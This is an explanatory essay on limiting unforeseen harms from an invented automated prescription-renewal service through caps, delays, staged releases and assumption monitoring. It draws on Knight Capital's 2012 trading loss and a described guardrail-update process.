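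Counting all admissions is better for detecting unidentified harms than counting only known side effects, because such a harm may appear under an unexpected diagnosis. But if the service tests 200 diagnoses separately, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about ten will look unusual by chance. The service should check any unusual result against new data before acting on it, unless the possible harm is too serious for it to wait.

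Reports from patients, pharmacists and physicians can reveal harms that nobody thought to count. A report form should have people describe what happened before they name a cause, since a list of known causes encourages them to choose one. People should also be able to file a report if they aren't sure the service was responsible. Reports can be the earliest warning, but their number is a poor measure of harm because it depends on who bothers to report.

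### Capping, delaying and reversing

An operator can reduce the harm from a fault without knowing what the fault is. Suppose a service makes n decisions a day, a new version handles a share s of them, and a fault makes a share h of those harmful. If someone stops the fault after T days, the number of people harmed is

n × s × h × T.

At the invented service, a fault that harms 5 per cent of patients would harm 10,000 × 1 × 0.05 × 7 = 3,500 people if it ran at full scale for a week. If the new version handled only 1 per cent of renewals, the same fault would harm 35.

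An exposure limit caps how much a system can do or lose before a person checks it, whatever the cause of the problem. In the earlier example, a software fault makes the agent renew drug D for 2,000 patients a day instead of 500. If the service stops renewals of any drug at 1.5 times the usual daily number, it will stop drug D at 750 renewals. About 560 patients would then get the wrong drug that day instead of 1,500, and someone would find out why the cap was reached. A permit-list similarly limits exposure to drugs nobody has assessed.

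The same cap would do nothing about the fault that harms 5 per cent of patients, because the number of renewals would stay at 10,000. An exposure limit works best when the quantity it caps is closely related to the harm, as money is in trading. The number of prescriptions predicts much less reliably how many patients will be hurt.

A delay gives people time to cancel a decision before it takes effect. The service could wait two days before sending each authorisation, provided the patient has enough tablets left. If it learned of a fault from another hospital's warning, it could cancel two days of renewals, which would spare 1,000 people in the example. If it learned of the fault only from injured patients, the delay would spare nobody, because the injuries that reveal the fault would also start two days later. Delays therefore help mainly when something other than the harm can reveal the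 fault.

Operators can also choose actions that are easier to undo. Marking an allergy as inactive instead of deleting it lets someone restore the entry. If a drug does damage only after 40 days, a service that prescribes a 30-day supply can change it before then, whereas a patient with a 90-day supply will still have tablets at home and may be hard to reach. However, smaller supplies mean more requests for the patient and more work for the service.

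### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, a new version starts with a small share of decisions, and the operator increases the share only if nothing seems wrong. At 1 per cent, the new version of the invented service would handle 700 renewals a week. The operator should choose those 700 patients at random and compare them with patients whose renewals the old version handled. The operator should also decide in advance which results would stop the release, since people who want to launch a product can usually explain away a few bad cases.

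A fault that harmed 35 of the 700 should be visible if the service follows them up. Rare harm is much harder to find, because if a fault harms one patient in 10,000, there is only a 7 per cent chance that the 700 renewals include a case. The service would have to stay at 1 per cent for about 300 days to have a 95 per cent chance of including one, and a single case might still look like chance.

Slow harm can be even more dangerous. Suppose that 5 per cent of renewals damage the patient's kidneys, but symptoms appear only after 90 days. The operator sees nothing wrong after a week at 1 per cent and moves the new version to full scale. By the time the first patients fall ill, it has made about 41,500 harmful renewals in 83 days at full scale. If it had stayed at 1 per cent for all 90 days, the number would be about 450. Without a blood test that shows the damage before symptoms appear, the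 operator would need some reason to suspect slow harm to justify waiting that long.

Other harms appear only when a system is large or busy. A ten-car trial of Waymo's confirmation requests, for example, could have gone without problems. The early stages may also leave out the people most at risk, as when a service begins with healthy adults and adds pregnant patients last. Releasing a new version in stages does not help with a danger that the old version shares, because both groups of patients will suffer the same harm.

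### Monitoring the assumptions behind the safety argument

An operator's case that a system is safe depends on assumptions, some of which can fail before anyone is hurt. The operator can write these assumptions down, check whether they still hold and decide in advance what to do if they don't.

| Assumption (invented service) | What to measure | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results arrive within two weeks | Time from order to result | Order tests earlier |
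| The guardrail checks every renewal | Guardrail's log against the pharmacy's list of authorisations | Stop sending authorisations until someone finds the bypass |
| Patients resemble those in the audits | Age, illnesses and drugs of current patients | Send unfamiliar groups to a physician |
| The decision system is the version that testers examined | Version number on each decision | Return to the tested version |

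This kind of monitoring can protect people from a danger nobody has described. If the service's audits covered only adults, children's renewals should go to a physician even if no one can say what might go wrong. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, propose tracking how often a guardrail blocks, escalates or times out for each version, so that operators can pause or reverse a release when the pattern changes.

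The table can include only assumptions that someone has noticed. A service in 1988 is unlikely to have listed "patients do not take this drug with grapefruit juice". Changes can also be harmless, so a monitor that reacts to every small shift will keep sending ordinary cases back to physicians.

### Knight Capital's loss of August 2012

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault its staff had not foreseen. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) contains the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

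The fault was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight began installing new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and used the same on-off flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

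Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but this did not reveal the mistake. The code was for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August, so the orders that would trigger the fault did not arrive until then. Staging the installation limited how many servers had the new code each day, but not how many orders the router could send once trading began.

That morning, the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough shares. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

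Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the opening, technicians looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if that version can handle the current inputs.

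### Limits that could have contained Knight's loss

The SEC's market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), was already in force. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm. These controls must also be reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed appropriate price or size limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

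| Type of control | What Knight had | What could have limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital at risk | A $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, with no link to order entry | Block new orders when the account or the firm reaches its limit |
| Size over a short period, or duplicates | No comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Stop the router when it sends more shares than customers ordered |
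| Price | A 9.5 per cent price limit that did not apply to these 212 orders | Apply the limit to every order |

The capital limit would probably have been the most effective. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute, so at that pace they would have passed $2 million in about a second. The firm eventually lost about 7 per cent of the value of these positions, which on $2 million would have been $140,000. The loss would have been higher if many orders were already on their way to the exchanges, but a loss of $460 million would have been very unlikely.

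A limit on the size of single orders would have done little, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares. The price limit would also have been a weak defence, because it allowed any trade within 9.5 per cent of the market price. The price moved by more than 10 per cent in only 37 of the 154 stocks.

Setting a capital limit, or comparing the shares leaving the router with those customers had ordered, did not require knowing about Power Peg. Knight had a tool that showed its positions, and senior staff noticed the large volume when the market opened. But the tool could not stop orders, did not display the limits, and ran late when trading was heavy. The account also collected shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

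Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011, mostly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to that system but did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders whatever their source or cause. The SEC criticised it for fixing only the exact problem that had occurred. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the agency had brought under the rule.

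The rule does not specify how large a limit should be. Mondaq notes that SEC staff leave the amount to "reasonable business judgment", so a firm can set a limit too high to matter, as Citigroup did for single orders. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists other common faults in *Market Access Rule*. Some firms exclude certain types of order, check each system separately without adding up the total, or raise a limit temporarily and never lower it. FINRA recommends hard blocks, a process for returning temporary limits to their original values, and regular checks that each limit is still reasonable.

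Even earlier, in 1998, US regulators adopted a neighbouring rule that requires certain derivatives dealers to have procedures "to contain the extent of losses arising from unidentified deficiencies" in their operating systems.

### Turning a discovered risk into a new check

Once someone has discovered a danger, the operator can write a specific check for it. Malomgré and Simoens describe a way to do this without retraining the decision system. They keep the component that judges decisions separate from the one that proposes them, and change only the judging component and the records and thresholds around it. Suppose the invented service learns that St John's wort can make ciclosporin fail. Their process would run roughly as follows:

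1. A tester or a monitoring program records a suspect renewal, with the guardrail's scores and version number.
2. Reviewers compare it with the service's written safety requirements and confirm that the guardrail should have stopped it.
3. The service groups it with similar cases, such as other remedies that weaken transplant drugs, and decides how urgent the group is.
4. Engineers write a correction and run it on stored test cases, including harmless renewals that should still pass.
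5. An authorised person signs the new version, and the service releases it to a small share of renewals, then a larger share, then all of them. If it causes problems, the service returns to an earlier approved version.

In the first step, testers prioritise cases that the guardrail confidently called safe, much as Beat the Machine pays most for confident errors. The guardrail also tracks how thoroughly people have audited each kind of case, and can stop a high-risk decision of a kind that has been audited too little, even if it scored as safe. This gives some protection in areas that nobody has examined, although auditors still find only the harms they can recognise.

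Version numbers also let the service find every ciclosporin renewal approved before the new check was added and contact the patients who take St John's wort. Otherwise, the check would not protect those patients until they next asked for tablets.

Releasing a safety correction slowly can itself be dangerous. If a fault is harming 500 people a day, a correction that covers 1 per cent of renewals for a week would leave 495 people a day unprotected. In an emergency, the service should immediately stop all renewals that might be affected, send the urgent ones to physicians, and then test a more precise check that lets harmless renewals through.

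Malomgré and Simoens tested the process on 15 fixed cases from an imaginary patient-messaging service:

| Version | Allowed | Blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| After the first update | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After the second update | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The test shows that updates can turn uncertain cases into clear decisions while the program that writes the messages stays the same. It used the same 15 cases throughout, so it provides no evidence about new ones. In another demonstration, the updates removed all 4,927 known errors from a learned scoring model without damaging any of the 783 points it was meant to accept. The researchers had defined those errors in advance, so the demonstration did not test whether the system could discover errors. Malomgré and Simoens do not claim that the system is safe for real use or clinically valid, and they leave the cost of human review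 and the delay for further study.

Small, local corrections are quick to test and easy to reverse, but they can repeat Knight's mistake. A rule about St John's wort and ciclosporin does not protect patients from the next remedy with the same effect. Grouping similar cases helps if someone also asks whether a broader measure, such as regular blood tests for everyone on ciclosporin, would catch causes not yet found.

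### What these precautions cost

Delays, caps and staged releases hold back good decisions along with bad ones. Suppose a new version of the invented service would prevent 4 of the 20 serious harms a day. Keeping it at 1 per cent for a week would allow about 28 harms that a full release would have prevented. If the version contains a fault that harms 5 per cent of patients, and the service detects it within that week, staging would spare 3,465 people. On these figures, staging does more good than harm if the chance of such a fault is above about 0.8 per cent.

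The result is different for a rare fault. If the new version harms one patient in 10,000, it will harm about one patient a day at full scale while preventing four other harms. A long trial to find that fault could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Nobody can calculate the probability of a fault that no one has described, but the operator can look at how often earlier updates caused serious problems and how severe they were.

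Exposure limits block some legitimate activity on unusual days. If 900 patients ask for drug D before a long holiday and the cap is 750, 150 will have to wait, and some may run out of tablets. The service therefore needs staff who can quickly check why the cap was reached, and a fallback for patients who can't wait. A trading firm whose limit trips by mistake may be unable to complete customers' orders or sell holdings that are losing value, unless the limit still allows trades that reduce the firm's risk.

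Searching for unidentified risks takes pharmacists' time, because they must write test cases. Follow-up links renewals to hospital records, which requires access to private medical information. The service can reduce the intrusion by collecting only the outcomes and dates it needs, but a narrower record is less likely to reveal a harm that nobody expected.
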